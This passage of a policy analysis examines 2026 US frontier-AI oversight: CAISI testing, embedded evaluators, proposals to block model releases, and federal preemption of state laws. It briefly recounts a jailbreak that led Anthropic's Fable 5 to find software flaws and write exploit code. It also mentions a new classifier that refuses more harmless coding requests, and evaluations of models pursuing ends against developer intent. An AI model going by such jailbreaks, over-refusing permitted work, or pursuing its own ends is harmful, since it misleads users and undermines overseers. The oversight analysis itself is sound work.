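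The 30 days therefore come before this limited release, which may happen well before the public launch. The order does not require developers to wait for the government's results or to publish anything. Its threshold depends only on cyber abilities, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not meet it.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order as an important step, Newsday reported. Advocacy groups were less satisfied with how the administration carried it out. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to Trump on September 9, asked him to publish the confidential framework the agencies had drawn up. The case for publication is strong, because outsiders cannot judge a review process without knowing how it works or what a developer agrees to, though the government has good reason to keep the test questions secret.

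CAISI's own testing agreements with developers are separate from the order. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

Companies sometimes face pressure to take part in "voluntary" testing. After the government used export controls against Anthropic's models in June, OpenAI agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. Axios reported that OpenAI had wanted to avoid the same treatment, and that it released the model publicly in July after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department. A company in that position has little idea what will satisfy the government, which is one reason the company leaders want written rules.

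### The auditors due by December 31

The September accord between Trump and six companies added private auditors. It is formally called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, later agreed on dates with the companies. Stan reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. By December 31, each company is to hire auditors, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

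*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that these auditors will assess whether a company's internal controls work. They will not necessarily test any model before release. A company could hire an auditor on December 31 and release a new model two days later without breaking its promise. The accord could still help prepare for a law, because each company will have to find an auditor and give it something definite to check.

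### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the accord by letting outside researchers work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

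OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An embedded evaluator can see much more than someone who tests a finished product from outside, including models that the company never releases and how its staff use them. The comparison with bank examiners is imperfect because the government employs those examiners and a bank cannot send them away, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators and could decline to renew the arrangement. Amodei's proposal to make embedded evaluators mandatory would remove that option.

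### Finding enough evaluators and keeping them independent

Very few organizations can do this work. Anthropic concedes that there is not yet a mature group of independent evaluators, and Khan makes the same point about the auditors in OpenAI's plan. METR is part of both companies' programs, which suggests how few evaluators there are. Anthropic wants government to publish standards for evaluators, explore licensing them and help new organizations get started. OpenAI wants CAISI to certify assessors and give them grants.

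Anthropic's six-month deadline leaves little time for these measures. Illinois's schedule is more realistic because its audit requirement does not begin until 2028. Congress could start sooner with the few already qualified organizations, but it should not expect a competitive market within a year.

Khan proposes having government employees do the assessments instead. Private assessors make sense when there are too many companies for officials to check, as with the federal program that reviews the security of cloud services. With only about five frontier developers, government assessors might start sooner and would not depend on the companies for income. Khan accepts that a mix of government and private assessors may become necessary as model versions and internal uses multiply. The main difficulty is that the government would have to recruit from the same small group of experts, so the proposal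 addresses the conflict of interest much better than the shortage of assessors.

The second problem is that a company may choose the most lenient evaluator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could similarly pick which agency rated the mortgage securities they were selling. Anthropic suggests that government rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigor of their published reasoning, then randomly assign the best ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. Random assignment would work well with ten good evaluators but do little with two. Until there are more, it would help if government chose the evaluator and the reviews were published for other experts to criticize.

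Evaluators may also go easy on a company that pays them. Anthropic proposes that evaluators disclose their funding, shares and board seats, and that their former staff wait before taking jobs with developers. It also suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund or public money. OpenAI's blueprint calls for an independent auditor but lets each developer hire its own. Khan recommends rotating auditors or having someone other than the developer select them.

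A common fund is probably the most important of these safeguards, because no single company could then punish an evaluator by withholding a fee. Hassabis's standards body would have this advantage only if contributions were compulsory, since a large developer could otherwise threaten to leave after a bad result. The companies could still jointly push for easier tests, which is why the independent majority on his board matters.

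The companies' influence over the tests may be harder to remove than their influence over pay. Khan warns that they could shape what counts as dangerous even if CAISI wrote the final document, because CAISI would develop its methods with them and rely partly on their measurements. Some cooperation is unavoidable, since much of the expertise is inside the companies. Publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them, and using the secret tests that Hassabis wants would reduce the risk.

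### CAISI's money and staff

OpenAI's plan depends on CAISI, which has a small budget and unstable leadership. The agency receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April, the administration hired a director and dismissed them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director of CAISI. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems.

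Suppose five developers each release four models a year that need a full evaluation, and Congress allows 30 days for each. CAISI would have 20 evaluations a year, with an average of about 1.6 in progress at a time (20 × 30 ÷ 365). It would need staff for more than that, because several companies may release models in the same month. If CAISI spent its entire present budget on these evaluations, it would have at most $500,000 for each.

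Khan estimates that a draft House bill implied about $100 million a year, which would raise the figure to $5 million. Most of the money would go to people and secure facilities, since running a test is fairly cheap. AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra 12 times on AISI's hardest range, at a median of $168 per run and a total of roughly $2,000. Designing the range and interpreting the results took specialists whom AI companies also want to hire.

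OpenAI recommends making CAISI permanent by statute and giving it faster hiring, more competitive pay, and computers that can handle classified data. It also recommends temporarily bringing in experts from industry. Khan points out that this would create a revolving door between CAISI and the companies it tests, and that the blueprint includes no specific safeguards against it. Congress could require these experts to stay out of decisions about their former employers.

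CAISI would also have to test for more risks. NIST tells it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, while OpenAI wants it to evaluate loss of control and self-improvement too, which researchers have no agreed way to measure. Mandatory testing could sensibly begin with cyber risks, where good tests exist, and add other risks as the methods improve.

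### CAISI or the intelligence agencies

OpenAI wants CAISI to be the government's main institution for frontier AI safety, but the administration has given much of the authority to others. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an alert from the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the classified benchmarks as an NSA responsibility. The order does not name CAISI and gives CAISI's parent agency, NIST, only a consulting role in designing the system. The director of national intelligence also leads the task force that oversees the accord.

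The White House is drawing CAISI closer. In October, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that would embarrass the industry. Others think the connection could bring CAISI more influence and money.

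The NSA has advantages in cyber testing because it already has cleared staff, secure computers and secret knowledge of what foreign hackers can do. CAISI would need new clearances and agreements with other agencies to use that knowledge. But the NSA also exploits software flaws to spy on other countries, so it may sometimes want to keep secret a flaw that a software company should repair. It is also poorly suited to informing the public. OpenAI's plan relies on informing the public because CAISI could not stop a release.

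The best arrangement is probably for the NSA to run the classified cyber tests and for CAISI to coordinate the whole evaluation, bring in biological experts from other agencies and publish as much as it safely can. For this to work, Congress would have to protect CAISI's right to publish and make it harder for the White House to dismiss the center's director over an unwelcome result.

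## Whether the government could block a release

Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all want outsiders to test frontier models, but they disagree about what should happen when a model does badly. Anthropic would let a federal agency seek a ban, OpenAI would let the developer decide whether to release the model, and Hassabis would eventually keep the model out of the US market. In June 2026 the government held back models made by Anthropic and OpenAI without any law written for that purpose.

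### Anthropic's four violations

In his June essay, Amodei wrote that the government should have frontier models "blocked or reversed" if they do not meet high safety standards. Anthropic is more tentative in the framework it released with the essay. It gives legislators a range of options because it sees a lot of room for debate about how to stop dangerous models without giving regulators too much power.

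Under the main option, an agency would review the documents that developers and evaluators produce. It could act only if it found one of four violations:

1. The developer did not complete and publish its system cards, risk reports or independent evaluation.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access to do a sound evaluation.
4. The developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found that a model, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe in one of the four risk areas, even with its safeguards working.

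Only the finding of significant risk depends on how dangerous the model is. The other violations concern the quality of the review.

The agency could seek fines for releasing a model with inadequate safeguards. It could also seek a ban on the developer's further releases until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases it could ask for restrictions on models that customers already use.

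Anthropic suggests several limits on this power, and Congress could adopt some without the others. The agency might have to sue and persuade a court to impose the remedy. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency could get a temporary order, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency could not act on its own view of the risk. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and a developer could challenge a remedy through fast judicial review.

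With all the limits in place, the agency would be much weaker than the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), on which Amodei bases it. The listed remedies do not clearly include stopping the first release of a dangerous model. The agency could fine a company for a release, ban its further models or restrict a model already in use. The omission is probably a gap in the drafting, since Amodei calls for blocking releases in his essay and extends the power to training and internal use in his November outline, but Congress would still have to fix it.

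The rule against acting on the agency's own view would also prevent it from acting if a qualified evaluator with enough time and access missed a danger, even if the agency had intelligence that a terrorist group was already exploiting the model. Anthropic thinks a government agency would ideally be able to do the evaluations itself. In that case, the rule would protect developers only if a separate agency decided on enforcement.

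### OpenAI's position in June and September

OpenAI's blueprint of June 2 calls for CAISI to evaluate models and recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments." *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in Washington that week, Altman urged lawmakers to reject proposals that would make developers get federal approval before a launch. He asked them instead to put more money into testing at the Commerce Department and to hire scientists who specialize in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. The article relies on unnamed people familiar with his message, but their account matches the blueprint.

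OpenAI wants to protect iterative deployment, its term for releasing models in stages and improving them as people use them. It also argues that good evaluation needs many sources of expertise rather than "a single institutional gatekeeper." Its position has a weak point, because the same blueprint says decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to any one lab. Under OpenAI's plan, elected officials would write the rules, but the lab would decide whether to release a model that government experts considered dangerous.

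The blueprint would also require companies to adopt appropriate safeguards and would set enforceable consequences for failing to meet safety obligations. A court might therefore punish a company after a reckless release. OpenAI does not specify the penalties or say who would judge whether the safeguards were appropriate.

The three leaders agree less than some summaries suggest. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reported that all three want one body that can restrict access to models it considers too dangerous. This matches Altman's idea of an international forum that uses access to models and markets as leverage, but not what OpenAI asked Congress to do domestically.

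The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* suggested that the company had moved further in September. The article listed "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" among OpenAI's requests. Before anyone could deploy a model, it would have to pass a test of whether it pursues its own ends against its developer's intent.

In his September essay, the source of that report, Lehane does not ask Congress for such a gate. He mentions a gate only once, when describing what OpenAI did with its Astra model before using it more widely inside the company. He asks Congress for the testing, independent assessment, security and incident reports that the blueprint also requests.

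His position did shift slightly. He wants governments to set shared safety thresholds that determine when development should slow or stop, and he wrote that OpenAI would back serious bills even if it would have designed them differently. OpenAI could therefore accept a government power to block releases without asking for it. Altman and Brockman's November essay would not give government that power either, so the June blueprint remains OpenAI's clearest statement on the question.

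### What would happen to a model that failed Hassabis's tests

The voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan includes no consequence for a company that releases a model after a bad result. The mandatory stage would be stronger than Anthropic's framework because a model that failed would stay off the US market by default, without an agency having to go to court first.

Hassabis does not define a passing result. Defining one would be difficult because his benchmarks would identify frontier models by their high capability, so a model can't fail simply for being capable. The standards body would also have to judge whether the model's safeguards were good enough for that level of capability. Hassabis does not mention penalties or appeals, or say who would remove an unapproved model from the market.

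FINRA, his model for the new body, can fine brokerage firms and expel them, and a firm can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission and then to a federal court. But judges are wary of letting a private body make the final decision. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling one firm before the commission had reviewed the decision. A private AI standards body that could ban products would probably face the same objection, so Congress would be wise to have a federal agency confirm any ban.

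### A dangerous biological result under each plan

Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model, with its safeguards on, still gives a biology graduate serious help making a dangerous virus. The developer thinks the evaluator has exaggerated and wants to release the model next week.

Under Anthropic's plan, the evaluator's finding could establish a violation even if the developer's own report reached the opposite conclusion. The agency would sue, probably asking for a temporary order, and a judge would have to weigh the testimony of two sets of experts within days. The developer's best argument would be that the violation covers models "as deployed," and that nobody had deployed this one yet. If the judge agreed, the agency would have to wait for the launch. The company could then switch the model off within hours, but people would keep any instructions they had already copied.

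Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would make the same finding and recommend stronger safeguards. The developer could release the model anyway, as long as it published CAISI's findings and its own response. It would risk bad publicity, lost customers and lawsuits if someone used the model to cause harm. The blueprint would bar federal agencies only from using models that had not undergone a recognized evaluation, so the developer could keep selling this one to the government.

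Publicity is a poor deterrent in this case, because publishing a finding that a model helps with biological weapons also shows would-be attackers which model to use. CAISI could withhold the technical details, but it could hardly hide the conclusion if the law required the company to disclose it.

Under Hassabis's plan, a developer whose safeguards fell short could still release the model during the voluntary stage. In the mandatory stage, it would have to improve the safeguards and try again, or release the model only outside the United States. A pandemic that started abroad would still reach Americans, which is one reason Hassabis wants other countries to adopt the same standards.

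The case shows a serious weakness in OpenAI's position. A company can correct many bad releases afterward, but no one can recall a virus once it spreads. If the evaluator blocked a model by mistake, the developer would lose weeks of revenue and its customers would lose weeks of use, but those losses are small compared with the harm from releasing the model if the evaluator is right.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

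In the summer of 2026, the government restricted models from two companies within two weeks, before Congress had settled whether the government could block a release.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department cut off foreign nationals from both, and Anthropic disabled them for everyone |
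| June 23 | An Anthropic customer sued the government |
| June 26 | Commerce let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI began a restricted preview of GPT-5.6 |
| June 30 | Commerce withdrew its order |
| July 1 | Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide |
| July 9 | OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer so that its partners can use it to find and fix software flaws. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

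*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' very different accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the jailbreak could make Fable work as a cyber weapon. A senior official also accused the company of "recklessness," according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic answered that the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known flaws.

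Commerce acted through export control law, which lets it require a license before a company sends certain technology abroad. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. The department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic turned off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationalities.

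The letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's alert *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia, might use.

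Both are an awkward fit. Customers who use a model over the internet receive its answers but not its parameters. Commerce had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that this kind of remote use of software was not an export. The House had passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the law to remote access, which would hardly be necessary if Commerce already had that power. The military intelligence rule also names particular countries, while the order covered foreign nationals from every country.

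Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the government had at least a plausible legal framework, but he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the published text and called the legal backing "novel and uncertain." The government could argue that foreign companies could copy Fable's abilities by distillation, so giving them access might amount to transferring the technology. The essay found this argument hard to reconcile with existing rules, under which potential access alone is not a release of a technology.

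The factual case for the order also looks weak. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that three less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight other models the company tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration attack. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defense, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat them. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, said that the order rested on the department's evaluation of the risks and that CAISI makes such assessments. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers later agreed that both the original and the improved safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

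The dispute ended in a bargain. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then wrote that the models no longer needed a license. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce."

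Anthropic obeyed the June order while disputing it, and still held that the government should be able to block unsafe models. It wanted this done through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." It said the order did not meet that standard.

### The request to delay GPT-5.6

Quartz (2026) reported that the White House offices of the national cyber director and the president's science adviser asked OpenAI, without ordering it, to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6 so that the government could test the model. About 20 companies got the model first, and Altman told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer.

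No law required OpenAI to agree, and Trump's executive order had set up only a voluntary review. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary and Anthropic's situation as different. But the export order was only two weeks old, and OpenAI could see that a refusal might lead to a similar one.

OpenAI had shown GPT-5.6 to officials for a month and had expected to stagger the release, but not under such tight restrictions, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The company accepted the limits as the quickest way to a wider release.

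CAISI did the further testing. The government cleared the model on July 7, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the public launch followed two days later, 13 days after the preview began.

OpenAI's experience undercuts its argument against formal blocking power. Officials had no statutory authority to approve the release, yet they decided which customers could have the model. Hassabis drew a similar lesson from the Anthropic case, which he described to Axios as "a bit of a wake-up call." If the government has no formal power to block releases, officials may still make these decisions, but without published standards, deadlines or an obvious route of appeal.

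### How far the comparison with aircraft holds

Amodei compares frontier models with cars, airplanes and drugs, but the United States regulates these products differently. The FAA must certify an aircraft design before an airline can carry passengers in it. Carmakers certify their own vehicles and can sell them without federal approval, though the government can order a recall. The remedies in Anthropic's framework look more like the rules for cars.

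For many cyber risks, the power to recall a model might be enough. The developer of a closed model can turn it off centrally, as Anthropic did on June 12, while a carmaker has to repair millions of vehicles one at a time. A regulator could allow the launch, watch closely and step in if someone found a serious jailbreak. Recall is poorly suited to biological weapons, since it could take only one successful user to cause the harm, and to open-weight models, which the developer can't withdraw.

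Aircraft certification is also slow. The FAA typically takes five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft, while leading AI companies release new models every few months. Amodei complains that drug regulators take seven or eight years on a new treatment. A workable AI law would need a review deadline of weeks, with an extension for a real emergency.

Even the FAA can fail when it depends too heavily on a manufacturer. It left much of the technical review of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees before certifying the plane. After two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, the FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months. It should have that power, but it had approved a flight control system it did not fully understand. An AI regulator that relied on developers' own tests could make the same mistake.

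The comparison with aircraft certification is weakest on misuse. Certification mainly establishes that an aircraft is safe when a trained crew flies it, and airport security deals separately with hijackers. Testers of AI models have to consider hostile users from the start. Laws on explosives may be a closer match, because they also control who can buy the product. Giving a model to vetted defenders before the public similarly controls who can use it.

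A blocking law would also need a standard for how bad a jailbreak must be. No developer can yet prevent all of them, and Anthropic warned that applying the June standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How much more can the attacker do than with existing tools, including weaker models?
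- How many kinds of attack does the technique work for?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
- How easily can someone find it?

The Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first question, because other models could do the same things. A technique that worked on the first try and gave beginners expert help with many kinds of attack would score high on most of the questions. The scale is a sensible start, but CAISI should set the final version, because otherwise the companies would decide when the government may act against them.

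### Political favoritism

A president who can block a model can hurt a company he dislikes or help one that supports him. The Anthropic case makes this a practical concern. The Pentagon had already blacklisted the company, and Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had publicly celebrated the order. The later restrictions on GPT-5.6 showed that Anthropic was not the only target, although OpenAI received a polite request rather than an order. It is unclear from the public record whether officials acted out of hostility or out of frustration with a company that had refused to withdraw its model.

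This is a good argument for limiting the power to block releases, but a weaker one for leaving that power out of the law, because the suspected favoritism occurred without a statute. Rozenshtein concluded that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must supply meaningful standards and a defined process. Anthropic's requirement of equal treatment would help if outsiders could check that the government was following it. The current review process would make that difficult. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the public and much of the industry still didn't know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners, and that only a handful of companies had been present when officials discussed the framework.

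Courts would also have to rule within days, since the June order lasted only 18 days and an ordinary lawsuit takes months. Congress would also have to make the new procedure the only way to block a model on these grounds. Otherwise, an administration that disliked the limits could send another export control letter.

### Delay to defenders

Blocking a model also keeps it from people who would use it to protect themselves. The June order cut off the Mythos 5 partners, who were using the model for defense, and the first of them waited two weeks to get it back. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the model. Rozenshtein warned that such a ban could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

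The harm from a block depends mostly on how long it lasts. Based on AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind, defenders have roughly four to seven months before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. A two-week block would take up about a tenth of that period, and a three-month block would take up around half or more.

A law could reduce the harm from blocking a model's general release by letting vetted defenders use it in the meantime. Officials eventually did this for both companies on June 26. Choosing the defenders is difficult, because a list of 20 companies will leave out most hospitals and local governments, as well as the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software. Those groups need help at least as much as large companies do, so a short, firm deadline for the review would probably protect them better than a longer list of partners.

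### Foreign and open-weight rivals

The last objection is that American law can block only some of the models that matter. Hassabis told Axios that open-source models could have today's dangerous cyber abilities, and much graver biological and nuclear ones, within 18 months. The government could enforce his tests against companies that sell or host a foreign model in the United States, but it could not stop people from downloading one from a server abroad.

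Blocking a release is still useful when the American model is well ahead, because it gives hospitals, software companies and governments time to prepare. It may also slow some competitors, which can't distill a model without access to it. When an equally capable open-weight model is already available, blocking an American one achieves very little and sends its customers elsewhere. The regulator should therefore compare a model with what attackers can already get. It should not accept the excuse that a rival's closed model is equally dangerous, since the regulator could act against that model too.

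American open-weight models are the hardest case because nobody can recall published parameters, so the government would have to act before release. Anthropic's plan does not clearly give the government that power, and its revenue and spending thresholds would exempt small developers. OpenAI opposes giving the government power to block the release of any model. The mandatory stage of Hassabis's proposal would cover American open-weight models, but it has no start date.

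## Whether federal law should replace state law

A federal law on frontier models could override the laws of California, New York and Illinois or leave them in force. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept that Congress could override some state law, but Anthropic's conditions are much stricter. The White House wants to override more state law than either company does and replace it with less federal regulation.

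### How preemption works

Preemption is express when a federal statute states which state laws it displaces and implied when a court infers this, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a legal primer for members of Congress. A court may infer that Congress meant federal law alone to govern a whole field, as the Supreme Court has held for nuclear safety. States then cannot add rules in that field, even ones compatible with federal law. Courts can infer preemption even when a statute has an express clause, so the statute can displace more state law than it lists.

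Small differences in wording change how far an express preemption clause reaches. A clause on state laws "related to" a subject can reach even laws that affect the subject only indirectly. Congress can also bar state requirements "in addition to, or different than" federal ones. That makes the federal rule the single standard, and states can't require more even if companies could easily comply with both.

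Suppose Congress gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, as California does, while New York and Illinois required a report within 72 hours. The 72-hour deadlines would stand if the federal rule were a minimum that states could exceed. A single national standard would override them, though California could probably keep its identical rule. If Congress didn't say whether its rule replaced state law, a company could obey every law by reporting within 72 hours. To avoid the shorter deadline, it would therefore have to persuade a court that the deadline obstructed a federal purpose or that Congress had left no room for state law on the subject.

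When Congress has overridden state laws, it has usually put federal rules in their place. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, reviewed how Congress handled earlier technologies and found that it rarely took over a whole policy area. In 1967 it overrode state rules on vehicle emissions but let California, which had acted first, seek a waiver. On nutrition labels, it wrote tough federal rules that states could enforce but not change. The Supreme Court has also held that Congress can't simply forbid states to legislate in a field, but must also regulate the private companies or people involved.

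### The 2025 moratorium

OpenAI asked for relief from state laws in March 2025, when Lehane (2025) counted 781 AI bills proposed in the states that year. Companies that joined OpenAI's proposed voluntary partnership would get liability protections, including preemption of state rules on frontier model security. Meyer (2025) noted in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* that the partnership would not set rules. OpenAI was therefore asking Congress to replace binding state laws with an optional program.

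House Republicans soon proposed a broader measure, a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. It included no federal rules to replace those laws. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) called the moratorium the top priority of large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. The White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it too.

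Amodei opposed the ten-year freeze on state AI laws in a *New York Times* op-ed in June. He warned that AI was advancing too fast for such a long freeze, according to the news report *In 10 years, all bets are off*. He wanted a federal disclosure standard instead. In the meantime, states could pass narrow disclosure rules, which the federal standard could later replace, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. So in 2025 Amodei was willing to let a fairly light federal law replace state law, but Anthropic is no longer willing to accept that.

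Senators narrowed the moratorium by exempting generally applicable laws and tying it to federal broadband money, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican leading the effort, then agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, who abandoned the deal within a day. She told the Senate that the states had passed laws, while "this body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology" (IAPP, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*).

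Blackburn joined another Republican and two Democrats on an amendment to remove the moratorium (Route Fifty, *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium*, 2025). The Senate passed it 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, during a 27-hour voting session (Inside Privacy, *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*).

Opposition to preemption was weaker than the margin suggests, because Cruz himself voted to strike the measure after his deal collapsed. Still, the vote shows that a moratorium without federal rules had become very hard to defend. Supporters then tried and failed to add preemption to the annual defense bill.

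### The White House framework

Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws also told two White House advisers to draft a proposal for Congress. The White House published it on March 20, 2026. It asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard," in words quoted by Just Security, a legal policy site. A Mayer Brown summary on Mondaq lists the state laws that Congress would displace:

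- laws that contradict the administration's strategy for American dominance in AI
- laws that regulate AI development
- laws that restrict people's use of AI for things they could legally do without it
- laws that penalize developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models.

The last category matters most for misuse, because misuse is usually by a third party acting unlawfully. A state could still prosecute a hacker, but it might not be able to punish a developer whose carelessness helped the hacker.

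States would keep their general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, their zoning rules for data centers, and control over their own use of AI. They would lose their power over AI development, and no new federal agency would gain it, because the framework discourages Congress from creating a new AI regulator.

Democrats in both chambers announced a bill to repeal the December order. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* quoted one of them, Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, who accused the White House of trying to kill state laws without setting "even minimally acceptable federal guardrails."

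Blackburn had released her own draft two days before the framework. The draft would displace state rules on managing catastrophic risk from frontier models but let federal and state attorneys general and private parties sue AI developers for harm, according to the National Law Review. Blackburn had led the fight against the moratorium, so her draft is good evidence that some of the moratorium's opponents would accept preemption in exchange for enforceable federal rules.

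### The three-year clause in the Obernolte–Trahan draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a compromise in a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would set federal rules on disclosure, incident reports and audits, and preempt state laws on AI development for three years. In an op-ed quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), they argued that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines." Two more members from each party helped release the 269-page text, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Semafor called the preemption clause perhaps the most controversial part.

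For three years, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." They could still enforce generally applicable laws and regulate what companies do with a model after deployment. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* judged this restriction much narrower than the 2025 moratorium, but noted that many state laws don't separate development from deployment.

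Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, explained why that is a problem. The draft's definition of development includes training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy. No existing preemption statute uses the draft's phrase "specifically regulating," so courts would have no firm precedent. Bullock expects them to look at what a state law does in practice, however it is worded. The Supreme Court took that approach when it struck down a California ban on selling certain pork, because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which the state could not do.

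On this reading, the clause would almost certainly displace a Texas law against developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also displace state laws on children's chatbots if companies could comply only by retraining their models. Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written. He would accept federal rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports that displaced only their state equivalents. The sponsors could make that change easily, and it would preserve most of what they say they want.

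The time limit is useful because states would regain their power if they were dissatisfied with the federal system. But three years is a long time in AI. If the draft became law in early 2027, states could not pass new rules on model development until 2030, however capable models had become by then.

### OpenAI's reverse federalism

OpenAI wants to reach a national standard through the states, a strategy it calls reverse federalism. Several large states would adopt similar frontier safety laws, and Congress would then make the common rules federal law, displacing state law on the same risks. OpenAI would build on the California, New York and Illinois laws and add a formal role for CAISI and stronger federal testing.

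Lehane described the campaign in a spring 2026 interview for Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*. Congress was deadlocked, and he thought the big Democratic states would regulate AI whatever OpenAI did, so the company tried to persuade them to copy one another. His model was data privacy, where technology lobbyists had won nearly identical laws in many states while Congress passed nothing. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as giveaways, particularly because people could not sue over violations.

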